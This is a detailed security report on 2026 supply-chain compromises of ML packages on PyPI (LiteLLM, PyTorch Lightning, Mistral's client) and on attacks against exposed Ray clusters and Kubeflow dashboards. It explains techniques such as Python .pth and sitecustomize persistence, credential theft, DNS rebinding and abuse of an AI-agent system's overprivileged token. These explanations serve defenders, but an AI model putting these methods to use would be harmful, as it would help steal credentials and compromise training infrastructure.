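In March 2026 attackers stole a publishing token and used it to release two malicious versions of LiteLLM. Malicious versions of PyTorch Lightning followed in April, Mistral's Python client in May, and LiteLLM again in October. Each collected keys, passwords or access tokens from the machines it ran on, and each stayed on PyPI for less than four hours.

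Of the three packages, PyTorch Lightning is the most directly involved in training. A researcher defines the model and a single training step, and Lightning runs the training loop, feeding in the data, spreading the work over several processors and saving checkpoints. LiteLLM gives programs a common interface to more than 100 language models. A training team might use it to have other models write synthetic examples or grade answers, so it tends to run alongside the training program rather than as part of it. Mistral's client does a similar job, but only for models from the French developer Mistral.

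| Release | Date (2026) | When the malicious code ran | Time on PyPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 | 24 March | When a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy code | 2 h 32 min (PyPI) or about 40 min (LiteLLM) |
| LiteLLM 1.82.8 | 24 March | Whenever Python started | As above |
| PyTorch Lightning 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 | 30 April | On import | Reportedly 42 min |
| Mistral client 2.4.6 | 12 May | On import, on Linux only | About 3 h |
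| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | 21 October | Whenever Python started | About 1 h 45 min |

### LiteLLM in March: a security scanner that could read the publishing token

The attack began with Trivy, a program that scans software for known vulnerabilities. Akamai (2026) reports that on 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP used an access token stolen three weeks earlier through a badly configured workflow in Trivy's GitHub project. The workflow used pull_request_target, the same trigger that let the attacker into Ultralytics. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, the attackers then moved the tags in the project that other developers use to run Trivy automatically. A tag is a readable label for one version of the code, and anyone with write access can point it at different code. Projects that loaded Trivy by its tag therefore received a credential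 stealer without changing anything.

LiteLLM was one of those projects. *Security Townhall Updates*, by its chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), lists three weaknesses in the build system that made the theft possible. LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to a fixed version. All the build steps shared one environment, so the scanner had access to everything the publishing step did. The credentials for publishing to PyPI and two container registries, which the scanner did not need, were stored in that environment as permanent secrets.

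With the stolen token, the attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 soon afterwards. They bypassed LiteLLM's build system and its GitHub repository. The repository's code was not altered, so installing LiteLLM from source was safe. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) first suggested that someone had broken into a maintainer's PyPI account. Dholakia and Jaff later wrote that credentials had instead been stolen from the build environment, which agrees with PyPI's finding that the scanner had exposed a token.

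The malicious code searched for environment variables, SSH keys, database passwords, credentials for the three largest cloud services, and tokens for Kubernetes clusters. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own. It targeted much the same data as the counterfeit torchtriton package did in 2022, but focused more on cloud services.

A programming error in the stealer exposed the attack. Snyk reports that a developer named McMahon found his computer frozen, with its memory full, shortly after he had started Python. The stealer in version 1.82.8 ran each time Python started and launched another copy of Python to do its work. That copy set off the stealer again, and the copies multiplied until the computer froze. McMahon traced the problem to a file that LiteLLM had installed and published the finding, which spread through developers' forums within an hour.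 Without the error, the releases might have stayed online longer.

### Code that runs when Python starts

In the first March release, 1.82.7, the stealer was in the file for LiteLLM's proxy, so it ran only after a program imported that file (Willison, 2026). The second, 1.82.8, also had a copy in a startup file, so installing the package was enough to trigger it.

Pip installs packages into a folder called site-packages. Every time Python starts, it reads the files in this folder whose names end in .pth. These files exist mainly to tell Python about other folders that contain code, but Python also executes lines in them that begin with an import statement. A package that adds a .pth file to this folder can therefore run its own code in every program that uses the same Python installation.

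Suppose an engineer adds an evaluation tool to a model's training environment, and the tool brings in a compromised release of LiteLLM as a dependency. Even if the training script never imports LiteLLM, launching the script would also launch the stealer, because the stealer runs whenever Python starts in that environment. The stealer would have the script's permissions and any storage keys passed to it as environment variables. Training on many processors usually means starting many Python processes, each of which would launch the stealer again.

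A separate virtual environment would have kept the startup file away from the training script, since each environment has its own site-packages folder. It would have protected the keys less, because a credential stealer running in one environment can still read key files in the home directory if both environments belong to the same user.

### Forty minutes or two and a half hours

LiteLLM and PyPI disagree about how long the March releases were available. Dholakia and Jaff say PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes. PyPI says the first user report came 1 hour and 19 minutes after upload, and the quarantine after 2 hours and 32 minutes. If the upload was at 10:39, as LiteLLM says, the first report came at 11:58, but LiteLLM's figure would put the quarantine at about 11:19, before any user had reported the package through PyPI's reporting button. PyPI's figure is probably more accurate,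 because PyPI runs the index and holds the logs. LiteLLM told everyone who had installed or upgraded the package up to 16:00, when the files were deleted, to check their systems.

The download counts also differ. PyPI reports more than 119,000 downloads, while Daniel Hnyk, an analyst whose work Willison summarises, found 46,996 in PyPI's public download data for a 46-minute window. Both figures may be right for the periods they cover. Neither is a count of victims, partly because version 1.82.7 did nothing unless a program on the machine loaded the proxy.

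PyPI's figures show how quickly a bad release of a popular package spreads. Users normally install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, or about 1,700 times a minute, and PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of these installations fetch the newest version. Hnyk found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, of which 88% would have accepted the malicious versions. Developers who built a program on one of those packages could have installed the stealer without knowing that they used LiteLLM. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image were not affected, because LiteLLM had pinned the versions of everything inside it.

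Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, put the possible damage at more than 2,500 organisations and hundreds of thousands of build pipelines. The headline presents the exposure as fact, but the summary says the releases "may have exposed" the credentials. The figure therefore describes possible exposure, and the number of further intrusions may be much smaller.

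The LiteLLM attack reportedly led to a breach at Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers. PyPI's incident report names no organisation that lost credentials, so it is not evidence for or against the link. If the attack did lead to the breach, it reached training pipelines through a supplier, including those of developers that had never installed LiteLLM. A thief who copied the supplier's files could learn what its customers were trying to teach their models. Someone able to edit the files before delivery could also poison the data, but a report of a breach is not evidence that anyone did so.

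### What LiteLLM and PyPI changed

LiteLLM paused its releases, replaced its credentials and hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response company. It compared its 20 most recent PyPI releases with the matching source code and found no other altered releases. It then rebuilt its release process to address the three weaknesses. Tests, security scans and publishing would each run in an isolated environment, build tools would have fixed versions, and trusted publishing would replace the permanent PyPI token. The first release from the new system came out on 30 March.

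A token exposed through Trivy also led to malicious releases of Telnyx, a package for a telecommunications service. This time, reports from a group of trusted researchers caused PyPI to quarantine the package automatically, without an administrator. The quarantine still took 3 hours and 42 minutes, longer than for LiteLLM, because the first report arrived later and the reports then took almost two hours to reach the threshold for quarantine.

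PyPI's main advice to users was to adopt a "dependency cooldown", in which an installer ignores any version less than, say, three days old. A three-day cooldown would have kept out every release in the table above. It depends on somebody else examining the package during those days, but security companies routinely scan new uploads. A cooldown also delays fixes, so Dependabot and Renovate, two popular tools that update dependencies automatically, skip it by default for security updates. At Ultralytics, the release meant to fix the compromise contained the same cryptominer, so an exception for security fixes can let in a malicious version.

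### PyTorch Lightning in April: malicious code inside the training program

On 30 April, attackers published two malicious versions of PyTorch Lightning, 2.6.2 and 2.6.3, which were reportedly available for 42 minutes. The malicious code ran when a program imported the package. A training script that uses Lightning has to import it, so the credential stealer would have run on the training machine, under the account that owned the job.

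Lightning passes data to the model and writes the checkpoints, so a malicious version could in principle have changed either. The attackers instead stole credentials and used them to spread to other projects. Four weeks earlier, PyPI had described this cycle, in which malware on a developer's machine finds a PyPI or GitHub token, the attackers use the token to publish a malicious version of that developer's package, and the new version infects more developers.

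Credentials stolen from a training machine can be more useful to an attacker than the machine itself. A rented training server may exist for only a few days, and its owner can wipe it and start again from a clean image, but a thief who has copied its credentials can use them from anywhere after the server is gone. A typical job needs permission to read training data and write checkpoints, and often to upload finished weights and send logs to an outside service. If the storage permission covers writing as well as reading, the thief can alter a dataset that every later run will use, and the storage logs will show a valid login by the usual account.

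PyPI stopped distributing each of these packages within a few hours, but stolen tokens can stay valid far longer. The attackers compromised Trivy with a token stolen about three weeks earlier. Such an attack therefore continues after the malicious package is removed, until the victim has found and replaced every secret that the affected machine could reach.

### The Mistral client and the TanStack attack in May

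The compromise of TanStack's release system on 11 May started a worm, a self-spreading program, which researchers named Mini Shai-Hulud. According to LiteLLM's incident page, the attack produced malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm, the main JavaScript package index, and of two packages on PyPI. One of the two was Mistral's client.

Mistral (2026) traced its part in the attack to one developer's device. The worm published nine versions of three Mistral packages on npm late on 11 May (UTC), and version 2.4.6 of the Python client just after midnight. The npm and Python releases each stayed up for about three hours. The npm versions did not work because their setup script referred to a file that did not exist.

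The Python version did work. When a program imported the client on a Linux machine, the added code downloaded a second program and left it running in the background to collect credentials. The downloaded file had the same name as Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used model library, so an engineer glancing at the programs running on a machine learning server might well have overlooked it. Most laptops were unaffected because they don't run Linux, but nearly all cloud servers and training clusters do.

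LiteLLM did not pass the malicious Mistral client on to its users. It connects programs to Mistral's models, among others, but its developers had written their own code to contact Mistral's service and had never used the client.

The attackers also claimed to have taken about 450 of Mistral's code repositories, including code for training models. Mistral's advisory does not mention this claim. It reports "no impact on Mistral global infrastructure" and records the investigation as closed on 14 May, three days after the first malicious upload. This does not refute the claim. A developer's computer may hold copies of many repositories, or a token that can download them from a hosting service, and a company might reasonably not count the computer or the hosting service as its infrastructure. However, the attackers had an interest in making the theft sound large.

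Copied training code can help with a later attack because it tends to show where an organisation keeps its data, which packages it installs and which checks it runs, and developers sometimes leave working credentials in it. Copying the code would not have changed any of Mistral's models.

The TanStack attack reportedly also reached devices at OpenAI. As at Mistral, what the attackers could do next would have depended more on the code and credentials stored on those devices than on whether the company had published a malicious package.

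### LiteLLM in October: the official pipeline publishes malware

After March, LiteLLM's release process no longer held a permanent PyPI token that could be stolen, but in October an attacker took control of the process itself. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a mistake on 27 May, when a developer added a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. LiteLLM noticed quickly, overwrote the change and listed the exposed keys it had to revoke, but it never revoked the master key.

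The key worked for more than four months. On 10 October the attacker used it to enter the agent system, which let AI agents propose code changes on GitHub. For this purpose, the system held a GitHub access token that belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation, and LiteLLM had not limited what the token could do. GitHub normally asks owners to confirm their identity again before sensitive actions, but this type of token is exempt. LiteLLM could have created a separate account with few rights for the agents instead.

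The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) gives a minute-by-minute account of the attacker's next steps. On the evening of 10 October, the attacker added temporary branches to two internal repositories, started workflows that sent the stored secrets to an outside address, and deleted the records of those runs a few minutes later. The attacker obtained the tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights this way. The attacker also entered other internal systems and looked mainly for keys to AI companies' paid services. LiteLLM detected none of this at the time, and the malicious release came 11 days later.

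On the morning of 21 October, the attacker tried to make the release system fetch LiteLLM's code from a different repository, whose owner's name differed from the real owner's by one hyphen. The system's approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the restriction and then made the change.

LiteLLM releases normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the company's office, which no remote attacker could have operated. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to publish fixes more often, so any engineer could start a release and any other engineer could approve it. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one for each step.

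In its first notice, LiteLLM stressed that the attacker had overcome "multiple independent security controls". Jensen and Wang later conceded that the holder of the owner's token could have relaxed or removed the two-person rule without help, which means the controls were not independent of each other. They believe the attacker used separate tokens only to attract less attention.

Version 1.107.0 appeared on PyPI at about 11:40 UTC, and container images followed six minutes later. Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported the release at 12:06. LiteLLM's staff learned of it shortly before 13:00, before 6 a.m. in California, and PyPI quarantined it at 13:23. The container images weren't removed until 14:20 because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them. The first report came almost an hour sooner than in March, but quarantine then took slightly longer.

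In March, users of the official container image had been safe because it used pinned package versions and did not draw on the malicious packages. In October, the compromised pipeline also built the container images, and tags such as "latest" pointed to them. Users who had switched to the image as the safer option would have received the malware if they updated that morning.

### What the October release did

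In *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, Singh (2026) found two malicious programs in the package that ran whenever Python started. The first, which used a .pth file as in March, took SSH keys, cloud credentials, build-system secrets, passwords saved in browsers and tokens for AI tools. It also looked for the database of a LiteLLM proxy, where an organisation may keep the keys to every AI service it pays for.

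The second program used another of Python's startup features, a file called sitecustomize.py that administrators can create to adjust Python's settings. It stayed active in the background, and every hour it ran the stealer again and fetched new code to execute from a server that the attacker could change at will. A victim who replaced all the stolen keys but left this program in place would have lost the new keys within the hour. The program also let the attacker run any code on the machine, including code that altered a dataset or a checkpoint, though the purpose investigators observed was theft.

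The release would have passed a check of its origin, as the first malicious Ultralytics releases would have, because LiteLLM said "our own release pipeline built, signed and published" it. Singh compared the release with the source code and found that it did not match the commit it was labelled with, and that one added line in a configuration file had pulled in the malicious folder. These differences were easy to miss because LiteLLM's legitimate releases also differed from the public code in small ways.

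Wiz estimated that the credential-stealing LiteLLM release was downloaded about 49,000 times in roughly two hours (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen credentials for Amazon's cloud service to see which AI models each account could use. Criminals use such accounts to run AI models and leave the owners to pay, which Wiz calls LLMjacking. As of late October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach from the release.

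LiteLLM responded by removing every member from its GitHub organisation except one trusted account, and revoking all tokens for its internal systems and suppliers, whether or not the attacker was known to have reached them. In November it also stopped signing releases with a stored key.

### TeamPCP and the question of who did it

Investigators and journalists have linked TeamPCP to much of this activity. *Two Alleged 'TeamPCP' Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) dates the group's rise to late 2025 and says it made a business of planting malicious code in hundreds of open-source tools and extorting the victims. In August 2026, Australian police charged two men from Western Australia, aged 21 and 23, with a combined 14 offences. According to *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026), the authorities allege that both were "principal participants"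 who were paid in cryptocurrency. No court had tested these allegations when the charges were announced.

The evidence against the group is strongest for the March attacks on Trivy and LiteLLM, which used the same stealer and some of the same servers. However, LiteLLM wrote only that its incident "may be linked" to the wider Trivy compromise, and Trend Micro treated attribution as unresolved in its analysis of the attack.

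Krebs reports that the source code for the third version of the Shai-Hulud worm was published online in May. Other criminals could then run the same worm, so matching malware in two attacks became weaker evidence that the same people were behind both. In its advisory, Mistral named the worm but not the group behind the attack.

LiteLLM has not identified the October attacker. Like the March release, the October one contained a startup file and used a domain that imitated LiteLLM's. But security companies had by then published detailed descriptions of both techniques, and the two men charged in Australia had been arrested eight weeks earlier. The attacker could have been another member of TeamPCP, someone who had copied its methods, or a criminal who had found a working key in a public repository.

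## Exposed Ray clusters, 2023 to 2026

Attackers took over Ray clusters by finding ones that accepted jobs from the open internet and submitting their own. This was easier than the Ultralytics and LiteLLM attacks, which required getting malicious code into a package and waiting for someone to install it. Oligo Security, which sells monitoring software, disclosed the first known campaign against Ray clusters in March 2024, in *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*. Its researchers Lumelsky and Elbaz described a second in *ShadowRay 2.0* (2025). In both campaigns, the attackers mined cryptocurrency on machines from which they could also have reached models, training data and passwords.

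### How Ray accepts and distributes jobs

Ray lets one Python program use a cluster of machines. One machine, the head node, keeps track of the others, the worker nodes. A user sends the cluster a job, which is a command and usually some code. The running program divides its work into tasks, and Ray's scheduler gives each task to a node with enough free processors and memory.

Users submit jobs through a web interface called the Jobs API, which shares a network port with the dashboard, a web page for monitoring the cluster. Until November 2025, open-source Ray could not check who had sent a job. Ray's developers warn in its security documentation that anyone who can reach the dashboard, the Jobs API or a similar service called Ray Client can run any code on the cluster. An attacker therefore does not need to find a bug, because the interface is designed to run submitted code.

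A job submitted by an outsider gets the same access as the owner's jobs. On a training cluster, this access can include the datasets, the checkpoints and the keys to cloud storage, with permission to write to that storage if the owner's jobs have it. Ray also lets a program choose which node a task runs on, so a single job can list every node and start the same program on each. The 2025 attackers used this method to reach the worker nodes without breaking into each one separately.

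### The dispute over CVE-2023-48022

In late 2023, the security companies Bishop Fox and Protect AI and the researcher Sierra Haex disclosed five vulnerabilities in Ray. Anyscale, which maintains Ray and sells a hosted version of it, fixed four. The fifth, CVE-2023-48022, was that Ray did not check who submitted jobs. Anyscale refused to call it a vulnerability, or even a bug, and explained why in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023).

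Anyscale based its argument on Ray's purpose, which it described as "arbitrary remote code execution (RCE) as-a-service". One of the four fixed bugs had let people run code by sending the dashboard a malformed web address. Anyscale pointed out that this gave an attacker nothing new, since anyone able to send that request could also have submitted a job. On this view, everyone who can reach the cluster is already trusted, so the security boundary is the firewall or private network around it. Anyscale had considered adding authentication but feared that users would rely on it and neglect network security. It accepted that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add authentication in a future release.

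Oligo did not deny that Ray worked as designed, but it objected to the "disputed" tag that a CVE entry carries when the vendor contests it. Oligo argued that many scanning tools skip entries with this tag, so security teams never learn of the danger. It called this kind of flaw a "shadow vulnerability" and named this one ShadowRay. In early 2024, the Ray entry was missing from OSV, Google's database of vulnerabilities in open-source software.

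Anyscale's position is sound as a description of the software but was much weaker as a guide to how people deployed it, because a boundary outside the cluster protects only users who know they have to build one. Oligo found ready-made deployment files on GitHub that set the dashboard to listen on all of a machine's network interfaces and turned on port forwarding, a combination that could expose a cluster to the internet without its owner intending it. Oligo also reported that Ray's own Kubernetes guide encouraged people to expose the dashboard, and that the industry experts it spoke to had never heard of the Jobs API.

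When Anyscale responded to Oligo's findings in March 2024, it stressed that its own hosted clusters ran with authentication enabled. It could also control the network around those clusters, so it evidently saw value in having both protections. Saglam, writing for Anyscale in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (2025), called authentication "a missing layer" in Ray's security.

Oligo's claim about scanners was partly right and soon out of date. The security company Tenable published a check for the flaw, *Ray Dashboard Job RCE (CVE-2023-48022)* (2024), on 19 April 2024, within weeks of Oligo's report. The check tests a live system over the network, whereas Oligo mainly criticised tools that read code and package lists. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) now lists the flaw with a severity of 9.8 out of 10, though it still marked the flaw as "disputed" in August 2026. Oligo also had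 a commercial interest in the argument, because it sells software that monitors programs while they run.

The record's second weakness is that it names only Ray versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, although later versions also accepted jobs from strangers. A tool that compared version numbers with the record could pass a newer cluster that was just as open. For two years, updating could not fix a flagged cluster either, because no version of Ray had the missing check. Tenable advised users to review the security boundary and add layers of defence, which is close to what Anyscale had been telling them all along.

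### The first campaign, disclosed in March 2024

Oligo found hundreds of compromised clusters, each made up of many machines, and estimated that thousands of servers were compromised. The victims included medical companies, video analytics companies and universities. Most of the clusters already contained cryptominers or reverse shells, which are connections that let an attacker run commands on a machine remotely. Similarities between them suggested that the same attackers were responsible.

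Censys (2024), in *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022*, reported a lower count of 315 affected hosts worldwide on 28 March. Censys scans from outside a cluster's network, so it would normally detect the one machine that accepts connections from the internet and miss the workers behind it. Some owners may also have closed their clusters after Oligo warned them.

Oligo wrote that the attacks had gone on for at least seven months, but the evidence for this is weak. The earliest miner it noticed dated from 21 February 2024. An internet address connected with the case had been accepting connections on the relevant port since 5 September 2023, from which Oligo concluded that the breach "might have started" before the vulnerability became public. But an open port shows only that a machine was reachable, not that an attacker had already used it. Even the period from 5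 September to the end of March is slightly less than seven months.

The clusters held a wide range of credentials:

- passwords for production databases, some of which would have allowed changes as well as copying
- private SSH keys
- access tokens for OpenAI, Slack and the payment company Stripe
- Hugging Face tokens that allowed their holder to add or overwrite models
- access to cloud accounts and to Kubernetes clusters, often with full administrator rights

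For most of these, Oligo established only that an intruder could have taken them. The password hashes are an exception, because Ray's job history on some machines showed that attackers had repeatedly displayed the file containing the hashes. Many machines also kept a record of earlier commands, which sometimes included secrets that users had typed.

Nobody reported a changed model or dataset. Oligo wrote that an attacker "could affect an AI model's integrity or accuracy" and infect models during training. The attackers' access made this possible, but Oligo did not report that it had happened. A thief could also have used one of the Hugging Face tokens to replace a published model without touching the training run, though Oligo did not report that either. It probably had no way to tell. Investigators can easily find a miner from job histories and running processes, but to detect an altered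 checkpoint they usually need a trustworthy earlier copy for comparison.

### What the stolen machines were worth

Oligo estimated that the machines that might have been compromised were worth almost a billion dollars. It started from Amazon's rental prices. The most expensive GPU machine cost $858,480 a year, or about $98 an hour, and at that price a billion dollars would rent roughly 1,165 machines for a year. Oligo did not publish how many machines of each type it counted, so nobody else can repeat the calculation.

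The figure is an estimate of what the hardware would cost to rent, not of the attackers' income or the owners' losses. One of the attackers' mining accounts ranked 148th of 3,216 in its pool, a group of miners who share their earnings. This was in the top 5%, but the rank doesn't show how much the account earned.

A miner on an idle rented cluster adds to the training team's bill if the team keeps the cluster running longer or the system rents extra machines to meet the apparent demand. On a busy cluster, the miner slows the training run, and a team could not always make up the lost capacity by buying more graphics processors. These were scarce at the time, and Oligo noted that some of the models it found on compromised machines were sold out at the manufacturer.

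Anyscale described the affected clusters as "misconfigured" and released a program that checks whether outsiders can reach a cluster's ports. The company warned that a clean result does not guarantee that the cluster is unreachable, because a firewall may forward traffic to Ray from a port the program does not test.

### The second campaign, November 2025

Lumelsky and Elbaz noticed new attacks in early November 2025 and thought they might have begun in September 2024. They attributed these attacks to a group using the name IronErn440, different from the attackers in the first campaign. The group stored its programs on the code-hosting service GitLab, and compromised machines fetched the latest version every 15 minutes. GitLab removed the account on 5 November after a report from Oligo. By 10 November the attackers had moved to GitHub, and when GitHub blocked them on 17 November, they opened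 a new account within two hours.

The attackers used clusters they already controlled to find more. A compromised cluster sent small test jobs to other Ray dashboards around the world. Each test job contacted an address that the attackers watched, so they could see that the job had run and where. The attackers then sent the full program, and the new cluster joined the search. Lumelsky and Elbaz compared this to a worm and wrote of "exponential growth", but published no infection counts over time to show it. They believed that the attackers had automated the process, because the operation recovered quickly after each takedown.

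They also concluded from the style of the attack code that a language model had written much of it. The scripts contained neat explanatory notes and pointless status messages, and one comment, "Suppress the warnings inside payload as well", reads like an instruction to a chatbot. The attackers later removed the comments. The style makes machine authorship likely, although a competent programmer could have written the same program. It counted the cluster's processors and graphics chips and submitted a job that claimed 60% of them. The attackers improved it using Ray's own job logs, which contained detailed error messages explaining why earlier attempts had failed.

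The attackers took only 60% so that the owner's work could continue and nobody would investigate. They gave their miner the name of an ordinary Linux component and encrypted its traffic to resemble normal web browsing. On one cluster, Ray's dashboard showed graphics processors at 0% use while a program occupied 23.9 gigabytes of their memory. The attackers were less careful elsewhere, and some machines ran at 99% or 100% of their processor capacity. One compromised cluster had more than a thousand machines. Lumelsky and Elbaz valued it at $3 million in one passage and $4 million in another, again based on the price of renting it for a year.

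Rival groups competed for the same clusters. IronErn440's scripts looked for other miners, stopped them and blocked their connections. Some scripts stopped any program that used more than a quarter of a processor's capacity, except the group's own miner. A training program would often exceed that limit, and Lumelsky and Elbaz wrote that attackers frequently ended legitimate work this way. The group also used some clusters to flood other servers with connections, possibly those of competing mining pools.

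The attackers took database passwords from at least one cluster. They could also have reached a network drive, connected to one server, that held a 240-gigabyte archive of a company's source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz wrote that the archive would expand to petabytes. That would require compression by a factor of more than 4,000, which is hard to believe for a collection that includes model weights. They said attackers could have stolen proprietary models from other machines. As in 2024, they reported no altered model or dataset.

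### What the figure of 230,000 servers counts

Lumelsky and Elbaz wrote that more than 230,000 Ray servers were exposed to the internet. Later in the same article, they put the number at over 200,000 and described only "a portion" of those servers, without giving its size, as confirmed to be vulnerable or already compromised. Some later accounts reported 230,000 compromised servers, which the article does not support.

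The data came from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and include honeypots. Security companies had good reason to set up imitation Ray servers after the publicity of 2024, so honeypots may account for some of the growth. The size of the growth is also uncertain. The article compares the new total with "the few thousand" servers seen during the first campaign, which would be an increase of far more than tenfold, but the caption to its chart gives the increase as tenfold. The count is best read as a rough upper limit on the number of Ray servers that a stranger could find from outside, and it does not show how many training clusters attackers entered.

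### CVE-2025-62593: an attack through the browser

On 26 November 2025, Ray's developers disclosed a different flaw, which let attackers reach Ray on a developer's own computer. The attack could work even if the computer was behind a firewall and Ray accepted connections only from that machine. NVD's *CVE-2025-62593 Detail* explains that the developer only had to visit a malicious website, or see a malicious advertisement, in Firefox or Safari.

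Browsers normally prevent a page on one site from freely exchanging data with another site, and they tell sites apart by name. In DNS rebinding, the attacker waits for the malicious page to load, then changes the network address behind the site's name so that it leads to the visitor's own computer. The browser still treats this as the same site and lets the page communicate with Ray. Ray also rejected any request whose User-Agent, a label identifying the program that sent it, began with "Mozilla", as browsers' labels do. Firefox and Safari let a page change this label, but Chrome does not, so the attack did not work in Chrome. Ray 2.52.0 replaced the check with proper controls on requests from browsers.

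This flaw counts against Anyscale's original argument more directly than either campaign does. Owners who left clusters open to the internet had ignored the documentation, but this flaw also exposed developers who had followed it by running Ray on a laptop closed to the network, because the laptop's browser ran code from outside websites. The project's advisory, OSV's *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025), attributes the flaw to a "longstanding decision" not to authenticate the job interface. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62593* rates it one step below critical because an attack requires someone to open a web page.

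Two days after CVE-2025-62593 was published, CISA had evidence only of a proof of concept, according to MITRE's *Ray is vulnerable to RCE via Safari & Firefox Browsers* (2025). On 17 August 2026, CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities and gave federal civilian agencies until 20 August to act. cyber.trackr.live's *Ray-Project Ray Code Injection Vulnerability* reproduces the entry. *8/17至8/23 Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog(KEV)週報* (2026), from Taiwan's computer emergency response team, TWCERT/CC, lists Ray among that week's additions. In *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, Saglam (2026) confirmed on Anyscale's behalf that the listing was accurate.

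The entry does not identify a victim or attacker, or say when the attacks took place. Since CISA also counts failed attempts, the listing does not show that anyone took over a developer's computer, let alone a training cluster. The listing covers only the browser flaw. Oligo had published detailed evidence of real attacks using the older flaw, CVE-2023-48022, but *Anyscale Ray*, an undated page from the security-testing service Pentest-Tools, lists that flaw as absent from CISA's catalogue.

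### Authentication arrives in Ray

Anyscale promised an authentication feature in November 2023 and delivered it almost exactly two years later, in the same release that fixed the browser flaw. The feature, token authentication, requires everyone who sends a job to supply a secret string that the cluster's machines share. It was off by default, although Saglam's announcement had said it would ship as "an opt-out", which normally means on by default. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, issued a separate advisory against version 2.52.0 because of this default and rated the problem 9.3 out of 10.

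| Ray version | Built-in authentication | If an owner starts a head node by hand without a token |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2.52.0 | None | It accepts jobs from anyone who can reach it |
| From 2.52.0 (November 2025) | Available, off by default | The same |
| From 2.59 | On by default for clusters that a script starts on its own machine | It starts without authentication and logs a warning |
| From 2.61 | On by default for every cluster | It refuses to start |

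The last two rows come from Ray's documentation of November 2026. The changes do not apply to clusters still running older versions. In August, Saglam advised users to look for old versions in container images and long-running notebook environments, and to check their configuration files for dashboards that listen on every network connection. Oligo had criticised that setting more than two years earlier.

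By default, Ray stores its authentication token unencrypted in the user's home directory, where a credential stealer like the one in LiteLLM could copy it. The token never expires, and it is readable in network traffic unless the owner adds encryption. Ray's developers therefore still tell users not to expose a cluster directly to the internet without encryption, even with authentication enabled.

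## Notebooks, experiment trackers and pipeline dashboards open to the internet

Ray is one of several training tools that run code for whoever can reach their web interface. Researchers also use notebooks to try out ideas, experiment trackers to record what each training run produced, and dashboards to start jobs on a cluster. Attackers have taken over open notebooks and dashboards on real systems, mostly to mine cryptocurrency and in at least one case to steal cloud credentials. The evidence about trackers is weaker, consisting of published flaws and, in 2026, many attempts to exploit them, but no named victim.

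### What the tools can reach

A Jupyter notebook is a document that combines notes, code and the code's output. The user edits it in a web browser, while a separate program called a kernel runs the code, often on a remote server. *Jupyter Notebook Attacks Taxonomy* (2024) treats the connection between the browser and the kernel as a way in for attackers. Many notebook servers also offer a terminal for system commands. An outsider who gets into such a server can read the training data, edit a script or copy a key without exploiting a software flaw, because the server lets its owner do the same.

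MLflow is an experiment tracker that stores the settings and scores sent by training programs, along with the finished model files. It also keeps a registry of which model version is in use. To do this, it needs credentials for a database and file storage, and often for the machines that train and serve models, according to CrowdSec's *MLflow Authentication Bypass (CVE-2026-2652)* (2026).

Kubeflow runs machine learning work on Kubernetes clusters. From its dashboard, a user can start a notebook server or build a pipeline, a series of steps that each run in their own container. The user chooses the container image for each step, so anyone with access to the dashboard can run any program on the cluster.

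### The Kubeflow mining campaigns of 2020 and 2021

In April 2020 Microsoft's security staff noticed the same suspicious container image, containing the cryptominer XMRig, on many of the Kubernetes clusters they monitored. Most of the clusters ran Kubeflow, so Microsoft concluded in *Misconfigured Kubeflow workloads are a security risk* (2020) that the attackers had entered through Kubeflow. Microsoft reported tens of affected clusters. Security Magazine's article *Microsoft* reported thousands, perhaps confusing the victims with the thousands of clusters that Microsoft monitored.

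By default, Kubeflow's dashboard was reachable only from inside the cluster, and users elsewhere had to tunnel to it through Kubernetes' control server. Some owners changed a network setting that gave the dashboard a public address. Microsoft believed they did this for convenience.

Microsoft demonstrated two ways an attacker could run a miner through an open Kubeflow dashboard. The attacker could create a notebook server from their own image, which Kubeflow didn't require to contain a notebook. They could also run Python code in a real notebook and use its container's service account, an identity for programs, which by default could start more containers in its part of the cluster. According to Microsoft's summary of the campaign, the attackers used the service account.

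The attacks subsided after Microsoft's warning, according to The Record (2021), but resumed in late May 2021. *New large-scale campaign targets Kubeflow* (Weizman, 2021) describes how the attackers now created ordinary pipelines whose steps ran official TensorFlow images, with a start command that launched mining programs from GitHub. Machine learning clusters often contain TensorFlow containers, so an administrator who looked only for unfamiliar images would have missed the attackers' containers. The Record wrote that the attackers had modified TensorFlow, but Weizman describes the images as legitimate.

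The attackers deployed at least two mining containers on each cluster, one for its CPUs and one for its GPUs. They also ran a container that checked what hardware was available. Because they hit many clusters at the same time, Weizman inferred that they had scanned for targets beforehand and kept a list. A dashboard that had been open for weeks without trouble might therefore already have been on that list.

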